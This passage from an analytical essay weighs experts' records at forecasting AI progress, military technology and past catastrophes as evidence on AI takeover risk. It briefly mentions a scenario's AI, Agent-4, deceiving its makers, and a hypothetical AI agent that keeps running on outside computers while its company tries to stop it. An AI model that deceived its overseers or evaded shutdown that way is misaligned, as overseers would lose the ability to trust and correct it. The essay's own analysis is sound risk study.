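Timing explains only part of the disagreement, because the groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. They were far apart even on the death of more than 60% of humanity by 2100, which wouldn't require killing the last survivors. The worried group's median probability was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

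These forecasts rested on different assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to mammoths and other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The Forecasting Research Institute does not know whether professional training or personality explains these differences, but it noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and suspected that they might be more conscientious.

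A reader of the institute's summary offered a simpler explanation. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory because there is no precedent to cite, while a sceptic can just say that it has never happened. If this is right, the conclusion determines the style of argument. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same people trust long theoretical arguments about other subjects.

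One of the proposed cruxes provides the study's best evidence that people's colleagues influence their estimates. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Following colleagues in this way can be reasonable, because a colleague whose judgement you trust probably has a reason for becoming much less worried. But the two groups trust different colleagues, so the same news can push their estimates further apart.

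Differences in moral values seem to matter less. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed what leading proponents and critics of AI said on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that they disagreed mainly about cause and effect and about what will happen.

### What physicists, strategists and futurists might have in common

Physicists' training may partly explain their warnings about AI, but physicists with similar backgrounds disagree about the risk. Physicists are used to extreme quantities, and they know that their own field went from an idea to the atomic bomb within a few years. Tegmark even named his Compton constant after a story about the first atomic test. But Martin Rees knows the same history and still doubts that AI will take over. Hawking and Penrose proved theorems together about the origin of the universe, yet they disagreed about thinking machines.

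Personal connections could explain these physicists' warnings at least as well as their background does. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek wrote their 2014 article together, and Tegmark and Aguirre founded an institute together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the four had reached the same conclusion separately.

Much of defence analysts' work fits their reputation for looking for an enemy and then asking what that enemy could do. Vermeer's team at RAND examined the means of killing everyone, and people are the main danger in most of Mitre and Predd's five problems. But Richard Danzig worries a great deal about accidents, which need no enemy, and Admiral Mullen signed the call to ban superintelligence. Employers also influence what defence analysts write about. An analyst paid by a ministry to study Chinese missiles will write about missiles, whatever he or she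 privately thinks about AI.

Futurists have a reputation for extending trends, and some do. Moravec extended the growth of computing power, and de Garis extended the trend in war deaths. This annoys other experts. One of Field's respondents complained that by this reasoning transistors would eventually shrink below the Planck length, a distance far smaller than any particle. Good and Bostrom, however, argued mainly from what a very intelligent machine could do or would want. A trend in computing power can suggest when powerful machines will arrive but not how they will behave, so Kurzweil could expect humans to merge with them while de Garis expected a war.

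Futurists may also expect more change than other experts do, because people who expect 2060 to look much like today will not sell many books about the future and so are less likely to become futurists.

The labels "physicist", "military analyst" and "futurist" are hard to apply because they overlap. Kaku and Del Monte are physicists as well as futurists, and Herman Kahn belonged to all three groups. To compare the professions properly, researchers would need to ask random samples of each the same question in the same month. Even then, a difference in answers might come from the kind of people who enter each profession rather than from their training.

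### Jobs, books and headlines

Many of the people who speak about AI risk have something to gain. Soares had a book to sell when he spoke at Harvard. Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's estimate, sells the chips that AI companies need. Hanania's essay about how little AI researchers agree carried an advertisement for software engineering jobs at Mechanize, and he asked applicants to use his links so that he would get credit.

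Experts can also have interests other than money. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, which is pleasant to believe. He thought superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%. That seems to understate their interest a little, since they have a reputation for level-headedness and might not want to be seen predicting the end of the world.

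People on both sides have interests, so interests can't show which side is right. They are more useful for judging sincerity. Someone who gives up a good job to warn people is probably sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. Readers can check an argument, unlike an estimate, without knowing who paid for it.

The press adds its own bias, even when reporters quote everyone accurately. Suppose a reporter phones five randomly chosen AI researchers and prints only the highest estimate. A quarter of researchers put the risk at 25% or more, so the chance of reaching at least one of them is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. About three-quarters of articles written this way would therefore report a risk of 25% or more, although most researchers give a lower figure. A reporter who wanted to mock the subject could mislead readers just as badly by printing only the lowest estimate.

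### Are physicists speaking outside their field?

Many people object that physicists aren't qualified to predict what AI will do. Studying black holes doesn't teach anyone what goals a future machine will have, and people may mistake a famous physicist's guess for a finding. This objection is reasonable for Hawking but weaker for Tegmark, who has done AI research for years. It applies to doubters such as Penrose and Krauss as much as to the physicists who are worried.

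The usual reply is that an AI takeover is outside everyone's field. Yampolskiy, quoted by Field, says that AI researchers are typically experts in one branch of their subject, and that a software developer is not necessarily an expert in computer security. An image-recognition specialist may never have thought about how a government would respond to a hostile machine. Safety researchers do think about this, but they have never observed a takeover either, and nobody has been able to score their long-range forecasts.

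*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the main uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, not randomness. Its example is a die that you know has a star on one side and might have stars on three more. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, one in six is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say four in six. The gap between the two answers shows how much you don't know, and experience with ordinary dice won't reduce it, because someone has to look at the hidden sides.

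This reply removes a reason for ignoring the physicists without giving a reason to believe them. It goes too far if it means that everyone's opinion is equally good, because specialists know more about parts of the problem. Atmospheric scientists can say how much gas it would take to make the Earth uninhabitable. Military officers know how a launch order is transmitted, and machine-learning researchers are better placed than Kaku to say whether a chatbot works like a tape recorder. Tegmark's training in physics supports his claim that no law of nature forbids a machine more intelligent than people, but it helps him very little in estimating how governments would react to one.

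## How well have experts predicted AI and military technology?

Another way to judge experts is by their earlier predictions. Nobody can yet check a forecast of an AI takeover by 2100, but scientists have been predicting what computers will do since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1985 machines still could not hold a conversation or clean a kitchen. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

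Simon had some reason for confidence. He and Newell had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, which most people considered difficult intellectual work. But abilities that people find easy, such as seeing and walking, turned out to be much harder for computers than logic.

Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The New York Times reported that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

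Hinton's defence is partly right, though he predicted what the software could do better than how hospitals would use it. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, AI reduced the work of reading breast scans by 44%, and the radiologists who used it found at least as many cancers. But radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals keep ordering more scans.

### Do experts predict AI better than amateurs?

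Famous mistakes are a biased sample of predictions, because people enjoy retelling them. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions that Singularity Institute researchers had collected from publications going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each date to a single year and recorded how the predictor had reached it, for example by extending a trend, building a model of causes, making a philosophical argument or relying on an expert's authority.

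The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Any such prediction made in 1960 or 1980 was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it. Their most quoted result was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this result came from a spreadsheet error. The public version of the database had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column for predictions that rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's intuition without further reasons. An AI researcher who gave detailed reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and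 Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then compared the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. The table gives the share of each group's predictions that fell in each of two periods.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

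So the groups do differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Futurists' predictions are closer to those of AGI researchers than to those of other AI researchers. The table doesn't show which group is more accurate, because nobody can score most of these dates until human-level AI arrives. The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no better than amateurs, without providing evidence that they predict better.

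The database also made researchers look more optimistic about AI progress than they were. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, most of whom seem to have thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. But Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted the survey as one prediction, which gave it no more weight than a single enthusiast's magazine interview.

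### Predictions that came too late

In recent years, AI researchers have often made the opposite mistake, expecting advances later than they came. In 2016 AI Impacts asked them when a machine would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult American mathematics contest for undergraduates. Their combined answer was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its system had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human had scored 90. The same researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but students' use of ChatGPT was causing trouble for teachers by early 2023.

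Forecasts in the 2023 survey seem to have gone wrong even faster. Grace and colleagues report that respondents thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in leading mathematics journals. Three years later, even Sergiu Klainerman accepted that many of OpenAI's mathematical results were correct. Journals still need time to check them, but Grace and colleagues only asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, the forecast of 2045 already looks much too late.

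The researchers expected some advances too early. In 2016 they thought a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant can within about six years, and in 2023 they still thought this was some way off. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare had moved to later dates since 2016. Part of this shift could come from the survey method, which makes it weaker evidence that the 2016 forecasts were generally too early. AI Impacts kept asking about every task, even if a machine might already have done it. If the 2016 respondents said 2019 for some task and a machine managed it that year, somebody who answered "now" in 2023 would seem to have made the forecast four years later.

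The 2022 forecasting tournament provides a cleaner test, because its organisers defined each result in advance. Three of its questions were about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

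| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the squared-error score, where 1 is the worst possible result, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad scored about 0.95 and the other group's 8.6% scored 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

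The four results were not independent, since better language models helped with all of them. Both groups are therefore better described as having made one large mistake about the speed of AI, with the experts' mistake being smaller. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000, and the experts' at about one in 500.

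The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters said 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. This helps to explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

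Individually, members of both groups did no better than two very simple rules, which were to assume no change or to extend the present trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which favoured such rules.

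In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

### Kurzweil, Vinge and *AI 2027*

Ray Kurzweil has the longest record of any futurist. In 2010 he graded 147 of the predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and reported that 86% were correct, including 12 that he called only "essentially correct". Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong rated only about 40% of the same predictions as true or weakly true. A later group of volunteers assessed Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and rated about a quarter as true or weakly true and more than half as outright false.

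These scores differ partly because Kurzweil judges his own work generously, but also because his predictions leave room for argument. He wrote, for example, that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Dictation software worked fairly well by then, but nearly everyone still typed, so Kurzweil scores higher if the grader considers only whether the technology existed. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examine his predictions as one of five famous cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They conclude that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than experts' judgement.

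Kurzweil's forecast for AI may turn out better than his forecasts for everyday gadgets. He has long said that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince judges that it is human. In 2025 researchers in San Diego reported that judges took one OpenAI model for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has a bet on this prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, but their rules require each judge to question each candidate for two hours, so he hasn't won yet.

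Vernor Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a 25-year range that is easier to hit than a single date. He will have been wrong if none exists by the end of 2030. He also predicted that the means to create it would exist within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. That prediction is hard to judge, because the "means" could be computers that are powerful enough but that nobody yet knows how to use for this purpose.

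Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimated that AI progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their own story, *AI 2027*, and later revised this to nearly 75%. They published the story in April 2025, and in it Agent-4, the system that deceives its makers, appears in September 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, Agent-4 would appear around the end of 2028, and at 75% in the summer of that year.

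This is a respectable result for such a bold scenario, especially compared with Simon's twenty-year forecast, which is still unfulfilled after more than sixty years. But the 2025 part is mostly about AI agents becoming more useful and contains little about how a machine would come to deceive people or take power. The scenario's success so far therefore supports its view of how fast AI improves much more than its account of a takeover.

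### Military technology

Military forecasters have also been wrong in both directions. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1957.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory wanted to know how common such mistakes are. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, looked for works from the 1990s that described warfare in about 2020. They chose five sources, including a magazine article, an army study, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by an intelligence officer. They then worked as follows:

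1. They extracted 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided", and left out any that were too vague to judge.
2. They removed the forecasters' caveats. "X is possible if research goes well" became "X will be available by 2020".
3. Ten senior army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each judging only the subjects they knew.
4. Where the scores differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges and to clear published evidence.

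A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically advanced country had a tested, working system, sold one, or used one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, command systems and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that fire at targets in direct view scored only 0.50. The novelist had expected electromagnetic guns on gunships and lasers that could destroy aircraft, but O'Hanlon had correctly doubted that either would be ready.

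An older set of forecasts shows a similar pattern. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel later judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communications. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because its steady gains in power and falling costs were already visible in 1967.

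The 76% is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the forecasts were easy. One was for a precision-guided mortar round, which the Swedish army already had in service in the mid-1990s, before O'Hanlon's book came out. A forecast also counted as correct no matter how early the technology arrived. Kott and Perconti cite earlier work that counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted year. In that work, only 14% of forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded.

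The study also left out everything the forecasters failed to predict. If eight of a forecaster's ten predictions about new weapons came true, but the forecaster missed the weapon that decided the next war, the score would still be 80%, and an army that relied on the forecast could lose. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as predicting one that never arrives. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) nevertheless presents the result to NATO as "76% or better".

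Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argues that armies should make more use of long trends. For weapons from the longbow to the tank, he calculated how much energy each could direct at a target relative to its weight. This ratio doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. He thinks such trends continue through revolutions in technology because each new invention takes over as the previous one reaches its limits. This fits the tournament's finding that extending a trend is hard to beat. But a trend in the power of weapons can't show which side will use them well, or whether there will be a war.

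In 2000, O'Hanlon rated how much 29 military technologies would change by 2020. His *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018) compares those ratings with what had happened by then and examines his mistakes.

| Change predicted in 2000 | Technologies | Ratings he kept in 2018 | Ratings he changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | none |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 lowered to moderate, 1 raised to revolutionary |
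| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 raised to high |

O'Hanlon left 19 of his 29 ratings unchanged when he revised them. By his revised ratings, a forecaster who had answered "moderate" every time would have got 24 right, but would have missed the revolutions in computer hardware, computer software and robotics. Those three mattered more than most of the other technologies put together, and O'Hanlon foresaw two of them. Counting correct answers is therefore a poor way to judge a forecaster if a few questions matter far more than the rest.

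O'Hanlon says he underestimated robotics because he studied technologies one at a time. Small, cheap computers, sensors and radios together made drones possible, and the wars after the attacks of September 2001 gave the American armed forces an urgent reason to use them. He also failed to foresee how vulnerable armed forces would become to hacking, which he considers perhaps the most important change of the period. He expected computers to become much better, but he did not expect armed forces to carelessly build weaknesses into everything they connected to those computers.

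His corrections have also become outdated. In 2018 he still described drones as important only in "niche areas" of military operations, but by 2025 Ukrainian officials were attributing most of the casualties in their war with Russia to drones.

### What Tetlock found about experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the best-known study of expert forecasting. Starting in the 1980s, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Those who relied on one big idea did worse than those who combined many smaller ones. The experts whom journalists consulted most also tended to be less accurate, perhaps because journalists prefer to interview people who tell a confident story.

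This is a reason to be cautious about the famous people who dominate the public debate on AI, whether they are worried or reassuring. But Tetlock studied political forecasts, and famous computer scientists may know more about computers than famous pundits know about elections.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In tournaments that an American intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues identified the first superforecasters, who beat the other participants year after year. Most of the questions resolved within about a year, though, and the evidence over longer periods is mixed. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

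### Does skill at predicting AI carry over to takeover?

When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved tournament questions with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate. This doesn't prove that forecasting accuracy is unrelated to skill at judging long-term risks, because 38 questions on several subjects are a weak test of anyone's judgement about AI.

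Predicting benchmark scores well also shows skill at only the first step of the argument for a takeover, that machines will surpass people. That skill may not carry over to the other steps, which depend on what the machines will pursue, what people will let them control and how governments will respond. Hinton was wrong about hospitals, and O'Hanlon about armies, mostly because they misjudged how organisations would behave.

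The sceptics and worried forecasters in the 2023 study largely agreed on what AI would be able to do by 2100, so swapping their forecasts of its abilities would hardly have changed either group's estimates of the risk.

Still, errors in predicting the speed of AI progress matter to anyone who is reassured because they expect plenty of time. The LEAP experts thought a catastrophe more likely if progress is rapid, but even then their median estimate was far below Yudkowsky's.

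Better evidence would require scorable forecasts about the later steps. Armstrong and Sotala contrast Kurzweil's prediction about the Turing test with another writer's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, which readers have to study the paper to interpret. A scorable forecast needs a clearly described event, a date, a probability and an agreed way to decide the result. One of the tournament's questions meets this standard by asking whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which can be checked even if he is mistaken. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

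Forecasters also need to answer many such questions, since a single estimate of 10% is compatible with either result. If someone gives 10% to each of fifty unrelated events and twenty happen, that person's judgement is flawed.

One question about the later steps might be whether, by the end of 2028, a company will confirm that one of its AI agents kept running for thirty days on outside computers while the company was trying to stop it. Suppose a worried expert says 60% and a sceptic says 5%. If it happens, the expert's squared error will be 0.16 and the sceptic's 0.90. If it doesn't, the expert's will be 0.36 and the sceptic's 0.0025. Scores on a few dozen such questions would show who understands how AI systems escape control and how well people respond, long before anyone could settle the argument about takeover.

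## How reliable have warnings of catastrophe been?

Collecting enough scores on forecasts about escaped AI agents would take years. Experts have warned of other catastrophes since at least the 1940s, but their record is hard to use as a guide to how seriously people should take a warning about AI. Most of those catastrophes had never happened before, and a warning that leads people to prevent a catastrophe can look exactly like a false alarm.

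### Why a quiet decade proves little

Suppose a pessimist gives some catastrophe a 10% chance per decade and an optimist gives it 1%. Ten years pass and nothing happens. The pessimist gave that result a 90% chance and the optimist gave it 99%, so it favours the optimist by only 0.99 to 0.90. Someone who began by thinking each equally likely to be right should now think there is about a 52% chance that the optimist is right (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90)).

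Starting from even odds, five decades without a catastrophe would raise the probability that the optimist is right to 62%, and ten would raise it to 72%. Reaching 95% would take 31 decades, so the pessimist could be badly wrong for three centuries before anyone could tell from the record. A single catastrophe would favour the pessimist by ten to one, raising the probability that the pessimist is right from 50% to 91%.

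If the catastrophe is extinction, the record can only ever show that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was large or small.

A warning may also prove false because people acted on it and prevented the disaster. In the late 1990s programmers warned that computers would fail in 2000, because old software stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker counts this warning among the doomsday predictions that proved false, in an article he wrote with Martin Rees (Rees, 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*). The repairs may be the reason, but countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, so the alarm was probably exaggerated. Nobody can make that comparison for a global catastrophe, because we have only one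 world to observe.

Nobody has a complete list of past warnings, and people mostly remember the spectacular ones. The six cases below are all famous. Four involve physicists, and the other two, from other sciences, were chosen because one was a clear failure and the other a clear success. A different six could have produced almost any success rate, so these can't be used to estimate one. One of the six, the Castle Bravo bomb test, involved a reassuring calculation that turned out to be wrong, rather than a warning.

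### Two calculations at Los Alamos

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The heat from that fusion might then spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in 1982, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

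Teller worked on the problem further with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. For the reaction to spread, fusing nuclei would have to release energy faster than the hot air lost it. But hot electrons give off radiation, and air is so transparent that most of it escapes. The three physicists found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, according to their 1946 summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. At the most extreme temperatures, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating a large enough ball of air to those temperatures would have taken the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

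In 1946, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that a nuclear explosion was unlikely to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air. It still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory confirmed that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. Specialists took the warning about ignition seriously, checked it and correctly dismissed it.

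The number people now attach to the story is much less trustworthy. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton, after whom Tegmark later named his Compton constant. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives the figure in the interview as three in a million. Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been higher than that, and he said the calculations put it slightly lower. Engels and colleagues gave the figure as three in 100,000 and the Guardian as one in three million, so both are wrong by a factor of about ten.

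Kent, a Cambridge physicist, can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which anyone could derive one. In 2000 Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers he probably did say it. If Compton meant it, he was prepared to accept an expected toll of about 7,000 deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive.

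Bethe (1946) responded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to "much public discussion" of these fears and called the concern "very well taken". This conflicts with Nautilus's claim that few people knew of the fears before Buck's article.

Eight years later, Los Alamos got an important calculation wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had left the reactions of one, lithium-7, out of their model. Those reactions supplied most of the bomb's energy. Fallout reached several of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

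The designers of Castle Bravo understood the relevant physics and knew that the stakes were high, but still missed a reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller might have missed one too, but they guarded against error by deliberately overestimating the danger wherever they were uncertain. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than they had reason to expect.

### C. P. Snow's ten years

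C. P. Snow, a British novelist and civil servant who had trained in chemistry and physics, gave a speech to American scientists in 1960 called *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, the arms race would speed up and more countries would join it. He predicted that China and several others would have a stock of bombs in at most six years, and that some of the bombs would go off in at most ten. He called this "not a risk but a certainty".

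Snow's reasons were that plutonium was relatively easy to make, as physical scientists knew, and that if enough countries made enough bombs, some were bound to explode "through accident, or folly, or madness".

By the end of 1970, nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and none had gone off by accident, so it seems fair to count Snow's forecast as wrong. He could argue that his condition wasn't met, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all except underground tests in 1963. But he expected explosions because of the arms race, and the treaty didn't stop it. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing.

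Snow's statistical argument could be right about the long run without supporting his ten-year deadline. If the chance of a nuclear explosion is 1% a year, one will almost certainly happen eventually, but the chance within ten years is just under 10%. For a 95% chance within ten years, the yearly chance would have to be about 26%. The years since 1960 without an explosion rule out a risk that high, but they are consistent with 1% a year, which would give about an even chance of getting through 65 years. Snow was too certain, but he may still have had good reason to worry.

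### The bet between Rees and Pinker

On the website Long Bets, Martin Rees offered to bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Pinker accepted in 2017. The stake was $400, and the winnings would go to charity.

Pinker argued that very few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. He also thought any specific kind of extreme event that has never happened before is unlikely. Rees replied that rare, extreme events account for most of the danger in biology. A long run of years without a disaster can therefore make people too confident, much as years of steady gains can mislead an investor before a crash.

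Covid-19 then killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020. Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

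Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, explains that his bet with Rees had lacked the fixed deadline and fixed test that a bet needs. They took both from a Metaculus forecasting question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*. Rees would win if at least two of 11 named agencies said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks the virus came from the laboratory, objected that most of these agencies were never going to give an opinion and that one, Public Health England, no longer existed. Metaculus resolved the question as "No" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

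A few weeks earlier, Pinker had told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, and Rees also leaned towards a leak. Pinker therefore won the bet while thinking he probably should have lost it. The two men had agreed on a number of casualties and a date, but after the disaster they still couldn't establish whether it was the kind Rees had predicted. A disaster in which AI played some part could be just as hard to classify.

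### Famine and the ozone layer

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over. He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and India had needed enormous shipments of American wheat after two droughts.

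Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, killed perhaps a hundredth as many people as Ehrlich had forecast. He was reasonable to expect rapid population growth, and the population has more than doubled since he wrote. But he badly underestimated farmers and plant breeders. New varieties helped India to more than double its wheat harvest between 1965 and 1972. Indian farmers had started planting these varieties before the book came out, so Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the famine. He had also ruled out that defence by saying that no programme could prevent the deaths.

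The warning about the ozone layer proved much more accurate. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs don't break down near the ground, so they drift up until sunlight splits them and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions release it each time.

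Manufacturers disputed the warning, and later calculations made the danger to the ozone layer look smaller. In 1984 the American National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of only 2–4%. The following year, British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The models had left out reactions on ice particles in polar clouds. As at Castle Bravo, overlooked reactions made the effect larger than experts had expected.

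In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later banned it. Scientists who advise the United Nations now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Nobody can observe what would have happened without these measures, but a NASA-led simulation suggested that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

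Molina and Rowland were right about how CFCs destroy ozone, although they didn't foresee the Antarctic ozone hole. They described the mechanism in enough detail for other people to test it one piece at a time, in laboratories and with balloons and aircraft. Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine depended mainly on how millions of farmers would respond, which he could not test in advance. Much of the case for expecting an AI takeover is more like Ehrlich's forecast, because its last step depends on what people will do.

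### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Castle Bravo is one of the examples that Ord and colleagues use in an argument about very small risks. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. The real chance has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

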